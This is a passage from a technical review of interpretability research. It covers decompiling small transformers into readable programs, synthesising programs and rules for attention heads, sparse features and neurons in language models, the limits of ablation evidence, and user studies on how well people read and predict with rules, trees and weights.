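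The exact program can run to millions of lines. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold in every layer, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after four layers. Each head compares every pair of variables available to it. In the fourth layer, four heads comparing 2,000 variables account for about 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

To shorten it, the researchers replace a connection's signal with a learned constant and see whether the output changes. They do this for many connections at once, using gates that training can open or close, and minimise

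$$D_{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned})+\lambda\times\text{expected number of connections kept}$$

The first term measures how much the pruned model's predicted probabilities differ from the original's. A higher λ gives a shorter program. Pruning removes whole components first and then individual routes, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

Finally, where possible, the method replaces each remaining table with an operation from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the position just before this one". This works for 34% of the operations that select positions, 30% of those that produce the output scores, and 19% of those in feed-forward layers. People have to interpret the rest from heat maps or sample inputs and outputs.

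Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if the program gives the same answer as the model on at least 90% of inputs, and they keep the shortest program that qualifies. An input counts as a match only if every scored position agrees, which is a strict form of fidelity, though the 90% threshold is a judgment call. The evidence is stronger than for a surrogate with the same score because the researchers started from the model's own weights and intervened on its components to decide what to remove.

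### The three-line program

One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. The 16,201,616-line program came from a four-layer model for this task, and pruning reduced it to three lines. A one-layer model started at 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

In the first line, `s=[]` means the program applies no selection, so it averages over all positions equally. For the string "babc", ignoring the markers at the start and end, the average is 1/4 for "a", 1/2 for "b" and 1/4 for "c". The second line uses each character's share as its score. The third converts the scores into probabilities, and "b" gets the highest. Nothing in the program depends on the length of the string.

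The program extracted from a model that copies sequences without repeated symbols was slightly longer. It records which symbol comes before each position, then finds the position whose previous symbol matches the current one. Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has copied 14 and 23 so far. The current symbol is 23, which is followed by 6 in the input, so the model writes 6. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head and had already proposed that transformers copy this way.

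### What a failed decompilation means

The researchers trained models on inputs of at most 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, a model generalised to the longer inputs, and the researchers decompiled models for all eight. No model generalised on the other three tasks (addition, parity and copying sequences with repeated symbols), and decompilation failed. Of the 17 formal languages, 14 had a model that generalised, and decompilation succeeded for nine of them. One of the nine is trivial because it contains only strings of 1s, so the model needs no information from the input.

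Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a finding about transformers. If a model relies on a patchwork of heuristics that breaks down on longer inputs, there is no short program to extract from it. The pruning results support this view, since most of the failed models still needed a large share of their connections when the researchers kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned.

But decompilation also failed for five languages on which the models scored 100% at two to three times the training length. One contains all strings of 0s and 1s without "000", which an automaton with four states can recognise. Another contains strings of brackets nested at most three deep. The models for depths 2, 4 and 12 yielded similar bracket-counting programs, so depth 3 is unlikely to be too complex for such a program. In these cases, the fixed scaling did not reproduce the model's behaviour,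 so the failures may come from the method's assumption or from a quirk of one trained network. Failure was easier to predict for a language in which the last symbol other than 2 must be 0, because earlier theory shows that C-RASP cannot express it.

The researchers also took six models that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs only. Fixed scaling now worked for three, so their original failures came at least partly from erratic behaviour on long inputs. The other three remained too complex to match even where their answers were right.

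A repeat with ten random starting points per task shows that generalisation and decompilation don't coincide exactly:

| Task | Models that generalised | Models decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More 0s or more 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
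| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved strings of 0s and 1s | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Decompilation failed on at least three models that generalised and succeeded on at least three that didn't. A failure is therefore some evidence that a model has no short program, but weaker evidence than Huang and colleagues take it to be. Researchers could measure how often the method misses a program by testing it on transformers built with Tracr from known programs, much as Sovrano planted known rules to test surrogates. But compiled transformers are tidier than trained ones, so this test would probably be too easy.

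### Several programs for one behaviour

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that use different algorithms to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP solutions. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They then made 100 transformers for each solution, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

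Internal evidence can, to some extent, distinguish algorithms that give nearly the same answers. Sun and Toneva compare the internal representations of two models, and of variants that should use the same algorithm, without having to specify the algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with different sorting solutions had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. But they cite earlier work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that one algorithm can fit several circuits, so looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

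Huang and colleagues' programs were fairly stable. For 10 of 21 models, every pruning run that passed the 90% threshold gave the same program. For 17, every run kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published program. Converting networks to programs also removes some of the variation between them. The ten models for the most frequent character kept seven different sets of connections but all gave the same program, because the program doesn't record which head performs the computation.

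If a longer and a shorter program both match a model on over 90% of inputs, the shorter one is easier to read but may leave out a mechanism that the model uses on the other inputs. Publishing the inputs on which each program disagrees with the model would let readers judge how much is missing.

### Why whole language models remain out of reach

Nobody has yet converted a full language model into a readable program with these methods. Transformer Programs require special training, and Friedman and colleagues' largest used a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of at most 64 words. Huang and colleagues' method works on ordinary transformers, but only those that represent positions as GPT-2 does, and most current language models represent them differently. Layer normalisation may be less of an obstacle. Huang and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed it from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning,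 with little loss in performance, although the program would then describe the fine-tuned model.

Size is a more serious problem. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines before pruning, by the same count that gives 16,201,616 for a four-layer model. The method never enumerates these lines, but pruning would have to remove almost all of them to leave a readable program. The tables would also be much larger. Huang and colleagues' tasks use at most about 150 symbols, so a person can inspect a table of attention between symbols as a heat map. The same table for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens, would have 2.5 billion entries.

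Even a perfect method might not find a short program, because a language model's behaviour depends on grammar, facts and many unrelated skills. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that any simple RASP program could express all of this, and more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found induction heads in real language models, and others have started to write programs for single attention heads.

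## Programs and rules for single parts of a language model

A program for one part of a network only has to reproduce what that part does, so it has much less to describe than a program for the whole network. Researchers have written programs and rules for attention heads, sparse features and single neurons.

An attention head moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, it divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw from and copies a mixture of their information in those proportions. The weights for a whole text form a table with one row per token. A sparse feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that is active on only a few texts, such as those about cars. Researchers find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild the model's internal numbers by adding up a few entries from a big dictionary,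 each of which is one feature.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to write one program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on simple stories and record each head's attention.
2. Put the strongest 2.5% of the weights into a prompt, and ask for a Python function that predicts the head's attention from the sentence alone.
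3. Show the language model the function's best and worst predictions, and ask for one revision.
4. Keep whichever version does better on other sentences.

All the programs together cost about $150 to generate. A program for a head that always looks at the first token could be as short as this:

```python
def predict_attention(sentence):
    tokens = tokenize(sentence)
    n = len(tokens)
    attention = np.zeros((n, n))
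    attention[:, 0] = 1
    return tokens, attention
```

Other programs use grammar or punctuation. One example on an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, links each word to its grammatical dependents. Programs like this call a parser from a standard language-processing library. Such parsers are often neural networks, so a short program can still contain an opaque step.

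To measure how well a program fits, the researchers compare the real weights A with the predicted weights Â:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose that one row of the real table is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and the program predicts 1, 0, 0.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
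| Program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, although the program put 70% of the weight in the right place.

The next table shows the average scores. "Own program" means the program written from that head's data, and "best program" means the highest-scoring program in that model's whole collection. The paper reports two different averages for the best programs, one in its main text and one in its appendix.

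| Model | Heads | Own program | Best program (appendix) | Best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | – | – | 0.79 |

BERT, whose heads can also attend to later words, had the worst fit. Many heads in every model remain unexplained, and a substantial fraction score below 0.40.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because each head in a larger model is more specialized. The scores for heads' own programs are evidence against this, since they are much lower for TinyLlama than for GPT-2. A simpler explanation for the rise is that each TinyLlama head can be matched with any of 704 programs, and each GPT-2 head with only 144. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and its matches as less convincing than GPT-2's, which is hard to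 reconcile with an average of 0.79.

The best program for a head was one written for another head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama, leaving six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama for which no other program did better than the head's own. This suggests that the language model that wrote the programs was poor at working out what a particular head does, and that most of the success comes from trying many programs on every head. The winning programs can still be right, because a program can fit a head even if it was written from another head's data.

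It also means that many heads share a few generic programs, which may miss what is distinctive about each one. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and 20% on the subject of the sentence. The first-token program above would score 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, even though it puts no weight on the subject. That score is about the average for the best programs in the appendix. In Llama-3B, a narrow set of programs recurs across nearly all layers, and Hayes and colleagues note that heads with the same kind of program can behave quite differently.

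### Replacing the heads

Because the programs are executable, the researchers could test them inside the model by replacing a head's attention table with the program's output and running the rest of the model as usual. The program determines only which tokens the head attends to, while the head's own weights still determine what information it copies from them.

Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads with the highest overlap first. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by only 16%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a 16% rise is like going from 20 equally likely tokens to about 23. Accuracy on six multiple-choice tests didn't fall significantly until the researchers had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads. A program's overlap score also predicted how much perplexity rose when the program replaced the head, with a rank correlation stronger than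 0.9.

The wrong patterns did far more harm. Replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional pattern raised its perplexity by over 1,000%. In another comparison, 25% of Llama-3B's heads were each replaced with a random program from a different category, and the model scored 27.7% on HellaSwag and 25.7% on ARC-Easy, about the same as guessing among four options. The programs matched to these heads therefore capture something about where the heads attend.

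It is less clear whether the tokens a head attends to matter, because many heads may do very little. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing useful to copy. As *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, heads often put the surplus weight on the first token, which is called an attention sink. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that over 70% of heads behave this way. It also cites work on three recent model families in which deleting heads with strong sinks barely changed accuracy on a broad knowledge test.

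The first token often carries almost no information for a head to copy, so attending to it is nearly the same as switching the head off. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses this lack of information as one sign of an inactive head. A wrong pattern makes the head copy information from ordinary words, which adds noise to the rest of the network. This could explain why a wrong pattern is so harmful even if the head is dispensable.

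Deleting the replaced heads is therefore a more informative comparison than giving them the wrong pattern. If deletion also raised perplexity by about 16%, the programs would have captured nothing that the model needs from those heads. First-token programs are easy to write and fit many heads in GPT-2, so the heads replaced first probably include many that the model could do without. The model may still need some of them, since first-token programs are most common in GPT-2's early layers, while the best fits tend to be in later ones. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are not particularly complex, and say that the slight accuracy gains for some models at low replacement levels may resemble the effect of pruning. Their conclusion that the programs almost completely capture the role of 30–40% of heads seems too strong.

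### Rules derived from the attention formula

As with decompiled transformers, researchers have derived rules from GPT-2 small's weights instead of inferring them from examples. Each rule predicts when a sparse feature in an attention head's output will be active.

Let x_s be the network's internal vector at token s. Leaving out a constant scaling, the head's output at token t is

$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\,W_Vx_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_s)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_r)}$$

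The weight a_ts says how much token t looks at token s, and W_V determines what the head copies. Each x is approximately a sum of input features, where feature k has a direction d_k. The output feature has a direction u and becomes active when y_t points far enough along u. Substituting the features into the formula gives two numbers for a feature q at the current token and a feature k at an earlier one:

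$$\text{attention score}(q,k)=d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,d_k,\qquad \text{value score}(k)=d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

The first number measures how strongly a token with feature q looks at a token with feature k. The second measures how much looking there activates the output feature. If both are positive, an earlier k followed by q tends to activate the feature, which gives a rule of the form "k … q → active". The formula produces three kinds of rule:

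| Rule | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Both scores are positive | The feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier |
| Absence | Another earlier feature attracts more attention but has a negative value score | The feature is active at "com" after "://", unless "twitter" also appears |
| Counting | Several tokens compete for attention, so their numbers matter | The feature is more active when "games" occurs several times |

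The absence rule works mainly because attention is limited. For the web-address feature, "://" has a value score of 0.119 and "twitter" has a score of −0.007. If 80% of the attention from "com" goes to "://", the contribution to the feature is 0.8 × 0.119, or 0.095. If 50% goes to "twitter" and only 30% to "://", the contribution falls to 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.5 × 0.007, or 0.032. Almost all of the drop comes from the reduced attention to "://". A person looking only at texts that activate the feature would see web addresses and could easily miss the exception.

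Counting can arise in a similar way. If each "games" has, before normalization, a quarter of the combined weight of all the words other than "games", one occurrence gets 1/5 of the attention, two together get 2/6, and three together get 3/7.

GPT-2's input dictionary has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs. The researchers kept the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating each pair's effect on a small set of texts. The top pairs, joined by "or", form the output feature's description. When pairs were ranked by estimated effect, fewer rules covered more of the active cases, but precision was lower.

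The researchers concluded that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Later layers needed more rules, and the rules still fit less well. In the first layer, an input feature corresponds to a single token, so a person can read each rule as a pattern of words. In later layers, the inputs are features that need descriptions of their own, and the method ignores the feed-forward layers in between.

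Even 100 rules per feature is a lot to read. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2,048 features for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so a complete description could need about 29 million rules. Some of the rule lists are easier to follow than their length suggests. For example, one feature combines earlier words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with later ones such as "cruise" and "seat", so a reader can quickly see that it is related to cars.

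The test was also easier than one on ordinary text would be. For each feature, the researchers compared the texts that activated it most strongly with an equal number that didn't activate it at all. This leaves out weak activations, and random inactive texts seldom resemble the active ones. A rule that predicts activation whenever "If" precedes "then" might be wrong about many texts in which the two words belong to unrelated sentences, but few such texts would appear in the test. The researchers acknowledge that this choice of texts favours recall over precision. A rule that always answers "active" would get an F1 score of 0.67 on this test.

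Over a quarter of first-layer features had an absence rule, and such rules were more common in later layers. To check that the extra word suppresses a feature, the researchers inserted it into texts that activated first-layer features. Average activation fell, and it fell further with more copies, which is good evidence that the word has the predicted effect. But the researchers didn't replace any part of GPT-2 with the rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules are accurate enough to replace the features.

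### Rules for when a neuron matters

Sovrano and colleagues describe when a neuron affects whether a language model answers correctly. They gave three language models arithmetic problems such as "231 − 5 =", with whole numbers up to 299. They then switched off single neurons and recorded which answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In their illustration, switching off a neuron changes the answer to 231 − 5 from 226 to 235, but the answer to 12 + 8 remains 20. The rule for this neuron is that it affects the answer when the problem contains a subtraction.

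A "neuron" here is one number in the output of a feed-forward layer. Switching it off means replacing it with its average value at that layer and position, as measured on 256 prompts. The researchers did this only while the model was writing its answer, so the model had already read the problem normally. The full method has four steps:

1. A language model proposes yes-or-no properties, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". RuleSHAP uses these to learn rules that separate the problems the model solves from those it doesn't.
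2. A faster, approximate method picks out neurons that might matter.
3. The researchers switch off whole groups of these neurons. If few answers change, they discard the group. Otherwise they split it in two and test each half, continuing until they reach single neurons.
4. For each neuron they find, RuleSHAP learns a new rule that predicts which answers will change.

The group search resembles pooling blood samples to find a few infected people. For one set of problems with Qwen2-7B, it needed about 2% as many tests as switching off each candidate separately. It found 120 of the 160 neurons that turned right answers wrong when switched off, including all 48 with the strongest effects. But it found only 11 of the 168 that turned wrong answers right when switched off. Switching off a large group probably damages the calculation in general, which hides any neuron that would have corrected the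 answer if switched off alone.

A neuron counted as influential if the upper confidence bound on the share of answers it changed in one group of problems was at least 20%. A neuron could therefore qualify after changing only 11% of the answers in a small sample. A rule had to reach a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70 and fire on at least 0.5% of the problems.

| Model | Problems solved | Influential neurons | Rules that held on test data | Rules that held on all data |
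|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

Altogether, 241 of the 485 neurons had a rule that still worked on problems the researchers had not used to learn it. This is a stricter check than most rules for opaque models have passed. The result for Qwen2-7B is odd, because only 41 neurons had a good rule when the researchers selected and scored the rules on all the problems, which should usually be easier than predicting new ones. The test problems may have been unusually easy for these rules, or the scores may vary a lot because few answers change. The GPT-J results are weak evidence of how a model does arithmetic, since GPT-J solves only 2% of the problems.

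For every problem a model solved, at least one of the influential neurons changed the answer when switched off. For 72.8% of the problems Qwen2-7B got wrong, switching off one of these neurons produced the right answer. Users couldn't simply get the same improvement, because different problems need different neurons switched off, and the figure counts a problem as corrected if switching off any one of them works.

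A rule can also show that a neuron matters for subtraction without showing what the neuron computes. The neuron might detect the minus sign, or it might hold a number that every calculation uses but only subtraction requires. Some rules may only describe problems that the model barely gets right, where any small disturbance changes the answer.

Of the 50 neurons with the strongest effects in Qwen2-7B, 42 were in layers 3 and 4. An approximate method that traces contributions to the answer placed 37 of its top 50 in layer 27 and none in layers 3 and 4. Sovrano and colleagues think that late neurons contribute more directly to the answer, while early ones are necessary for it. Switching off an early neuron can therefore cause a failure that begins far from the step that chooses the answer.

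### What replacement and ablation can prove

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary if removing it makes a behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Neither property says whether a rule or program describes the component correctly, so the experiments support different conclusions:

| Explanation | Test | What success shows |
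|---|---|---|
| Program for where a head looks | Replace the head's attention with the program's output | The program's pattern is good enough for the model to keep working |
| Rule for when a feature is active | Compare predictions with activations, and insert words that should suppress the feature | The rule predicts the feature, and some words have the predicted effect |
| Rule for when a neuron matters | Replace the neuron's value with its average | The model needs the neuron's normal value on the problems that the rule picks out |

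Replacement tests a program more directly than the neuron experiments test a rule, because the program does part of the model's computation. If the program put the weights in the wrong places and the model's output depended on having them in the right ones, the output would get worse. In the neuron experiments, the rule never runs inside the model. It only predicts the effect of an intervention, and the intervention would be the same without the rule.

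When a component is ablated, or switched off, whether the model appears to need it also depends on what replaces it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the values to zero, from mean ablation, which uses an average. Sovrano and colleagues also tried replacing each neuron's value with the real value closest to its overall average. With this method, the number of influential neurons in Qwen2-7B for which they could learn any rule fell from 135 to 50.

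A model can also use a component whose removal has little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a circuit that helps a model choose the correct name in a sentence. Removing three of the circuit's main heads reduced the correct name's lead of 2.57 over the competing name by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Researchers disagree about what the backups do. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the model doesn't repair itself, and that some of its parts always counteract the signal from the main heads, so they counteract it less when it is weaker. In either case, a small effect from removing a head doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it. The same applies to neurons, so the 135 in Qwen2-7B may leave out many that take part in the calculation but have substitutes.

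An edit can also change a model's answer as intended without showing how the model normally produces it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses an experiment in which an edit worked only by sending a signal along a route the model doesn't normally use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that changing the output by intervening on a component doesn't show that the component is the only mechanism, or a necessary one. It recommends testing for both necessity and sufficiency.

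Researchers could test attention programs by deleting a group of heads and running the programs in their place. If perplexity is 20 in the intact model, 40 without the heads and 22 with the programs, the programs recover 90% of what the heads contribute. If deletion raises perplexity only to 20.5, there is little to recover, and even a perfect overlap score would be weak evidence about how the model works. If backup heads take over after the deletion, researchers would need to delete those too, or heads that the model normally relies on could look dispensable.

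## Whether people can read, predict with and correct induced explanations

Experiments with human participants have tested whether people can read, predict with and correct induced explanations. Reading means applying a rule, tree or program by hand and getting the right result. Predicting means using the explanation to anticipate how the model it describes will answer on new inputs. Correcting means changing a rule so that its results improve. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone can check a review for the words "bad" and "not" but be unable to predict how a neural network will classify the next review. Most of the experiments used tables of attributes or invented examples, so there is little evidence on text.

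### Reading tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared trees and rules with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with a label for each. People solved problems more accurately, faster and more confidently with the tables, and said they were the easiest to use. Larger classifiers made people slower and less accurate. The task was credit scoring, which suits tables because it involves few attributes. A full table for ten independent yes-or-no word tests would need 1,024 combinations.

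Other studies disagree about the best format. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one study in which trees worked better than tables for simulating investment strategies, and another in which structured if-then-else text worked better than both for finding specific conditions. It also warns that a list of more than about ten rules can be daunting. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) found that some features of the visual layout strongly affected how quickly people processed rules but had little effect on accuracy.

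Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2016 that people described a classifier's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from an unordered rule set than from an ordered decision list, according to Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. The likely reason, given in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), is that each rule in a list depends on all the rules above it, so the reader has to keep the earlier conditions in mind.

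Lage and colleagues measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. Participants used handwritten rule sets to answer questions about which foods or medicines would suit various aliens, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The table shows the estimated change in how long participants took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Foods | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
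| One more term in each conclusion | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of named and defined separately | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| Each condition repeated once more | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

New concepts had statistically significant effects in both versions, but repetition did not in either. (According to the paper's text, the effects of lines and terms were significant only for foods, but its p-values are significant only for medicines.) New concepts are common in rules for text, where the reader has to check a separate list to apply a predicate such as "the verb is in the communication dictionary". But the participants met new definitions in each question, and someone who uses the same dictionaries every day would probably slow down less.

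None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. This may be because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding almost all the others for mistakes on practice questions. Even the remaining participants were less accurate when asked whether changing one fact would change the result.

### Shorter rules are not always more convincing

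People can understand a rule without believing it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. In one pair about edible mushrooms, the short rule had a single condition about odour, and the long one had four, about gills, stalk, rings and spores.

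In one experiment, people made 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. They tended to prefer the longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, with rank correlations between extra length and preference of 0.37 and 0.20. Length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents or films. Many rule learners penalise length, which can make rules quicker to read and less likely to reflect coincidences, but this experiment gives no reason to expect people to find shorter rules more believable.

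In a further test on films, the researchers also showed people how often each rule was right and how many examples it covered. Their preferences correlated with the success rate (0.24) but not with the number of examples. People may therefore trust rules that rest on few examples too much. A cautious estimate of precision, like RuleChef's, would be safer to print beside each rule.

### Predicting a model's answers

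Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's answers from anchors, which are rules that nearly guarantee the model's answer on variants of one input. The 26 students in the study had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation and, for some tasks, a second. After each stage, they predicted the model's answers on new cases. They could choose "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to answer only if they were very confident.

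The tasks were predicting income, predicting whether a released prisoner would reoffend, and answering questions about two images. After participants saw one anchor, at least 93% of their answers were right on every task. After they saw one explanation from LIME, which gives a weight to each feature, between 57.5% and 98.1% were right, depending on the task. Participants answered faster with anchors, but answered only 25% to 43% of cases, compared with 54% to 89% with LIME.

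These results depend heavily on participants being allowed to skip cases. For the two tasks with only two possible answers, the table also includes an estimate of what overall accuracy would have been if participants had guessed on the skipped cases and been right half the time.

| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: right when answered | Income: right with guesses | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: right when answered | Reoffending: right with guesses |
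|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 54% | 64% | 83% | 71% |
| One from LIME | 89% | 68% | 66% | 55% | 98% | 77% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 72% | 25% | 98% | 62% |
| Two from LIME | 79% | 90% | 81% | 63% | 73% | 64% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 73% | 45% | 96% | 71% |

If the cases people feel unsure about are counted as chance-level guesses, anchors help on income but not on reoffending, and two LIME explanations do better than two anchors on income. These estimates are rough because people might guess better than chance on those cases.

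Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required an answer on every case. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One test had four stages:

1. Study 16 examples with the model's answers.
2. Predict its answers on new cases.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the answers on the same new cases again.

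In the other test, participants saw an input with the model's answer and predicted its answer on an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The next table combines both tests and shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | +1.7 (−7.7 to +11.1) | +5.0 (−3.6 to +13.6) |
| LIME | +1.0 (−8.6 to +10.6) | +11.3 (+2.4 to +20.1) |

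Only LIME's gain on the income dataset is statistically significant. The intervals are wide, partly because some combinations of method and dataset had only about three completed tests. Anchors may therefore give people useful help in predicting a text model's output, or no help at all.

Forced answers probably explain much of the disagreement with the earlier study. Hase and Bansal also chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their text model was right on 81% of all test reviews, so with ordinary cases a person could predict its answers fairly well by judging the reviews and ignoring the explanations. With balanced cases, this strategy is right only half the time. Which study design is better depends on how the rules will be used. A moderator who can pass uncertain posts to a colleague benefits from knowing when a rule doesn't apply, but someone who has to anticipate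 every decision needs rules that cover most cases.

In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, an accurate rule gives people no basis for predicting the model's answer to a changed input. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict its answer for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". This sentence lacks "bittersweet", so the anchor doesn't apply, and it doesn't imply that the answer will change. The model's answer was negative, and only 7 of the 13 predictions made after seeing an explanation of any kind were right.

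People's ratings of an explanation may not show whether it helps. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so they found no evidence that the ratings predicted success.

### Rules are harder to remember than weights

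A larger and more recent study, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), gave 340 people small decision trees or lists of weights that described a neural network. The network classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of the chosen cases. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Network and explanation | Accuracy with explanation visible | Accuracy with explanation hidden |
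|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, tree | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine, tree | 74.8% | 63.9% |

People shown weights did about equally well whether the weights stayed visible or had to be remembered. On wine, they reached 72.3% from memory, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the tree. On mushrooms, people did better with a visible tree, at 78.7% against 65.6% for weights, perhaps because the attributes combine less additively. Trees seem most useful when people can consult them as they work. Hase and Bansal's first test required participants to remember the explanations, which may have put anchors at a disadvantage.

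Participants also had to change one attribute so that the network would change its answer. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights but only 26.8% with trees. Rawshan and colleagues' simulations suggest that the tree's thresholds were often in the wrong places, so moving an attribute just past a threshold changed the tree's answer but not the network's. A surrogate with 90% fidelity can therefore still be a poor guide to what would change a decision.

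Predicting a model's answers is only one part of understanding it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats this ability as a minimum requirement and notes that it doesn't necessarily improve how well a person and an AI system perform together.

### Editing learned rules for contracts

The best evidence on correcting rules for text comes from a small study of HEIDL. Yang and colleagues gave four IBM data scientists the 188 weighted rules that a neural method had learned for finding sentences about communication in contracts. The data scientists, who all knew about language processing and legal contracts, had to produce a short set of unweighted rules that would work on other companies' contracts.

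HEIDL let them sort and filter the rules, see sentences that each rule labelled correctly or incorrectly, and add or remove conditions. It also showed how approving a rule would change the accuracy of the whole set. After about 30 minutes, each person had chosen 5 to 8 rules with precision and recall of about 75% or higher on the training contracts. Yang and colleagues estimate that writing rules from scratch would have taken weeks.

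| Rules or model | F1 on other companies' contracts |
|---|---|
| One person's rules, average | 0.32 |
| Two people's rules combined, average | 0.46 |
| Three people's rules combined, average | 0.52 |
| All four people's rules combined | 0.55 |
| Best individual rules, chosen automatically | 0.41 |
| Neural network using words | 0.44 |
| All 188 rules with weights | 0.67 |

The combined rules beat the neural network, but the average person's rules did worse than both the network and automatic selection. The combined score may be high mainly because one of the four participants was very good at the task, and less because people's work was combined. Yang and colleagues mention that one participant "subsumed the others in all combinations". If that means the other participants' rules added nothing, this person alone scored about 0.55 and the other three averaged about 0.24, which is consistent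 with the averages for teams of two and three.

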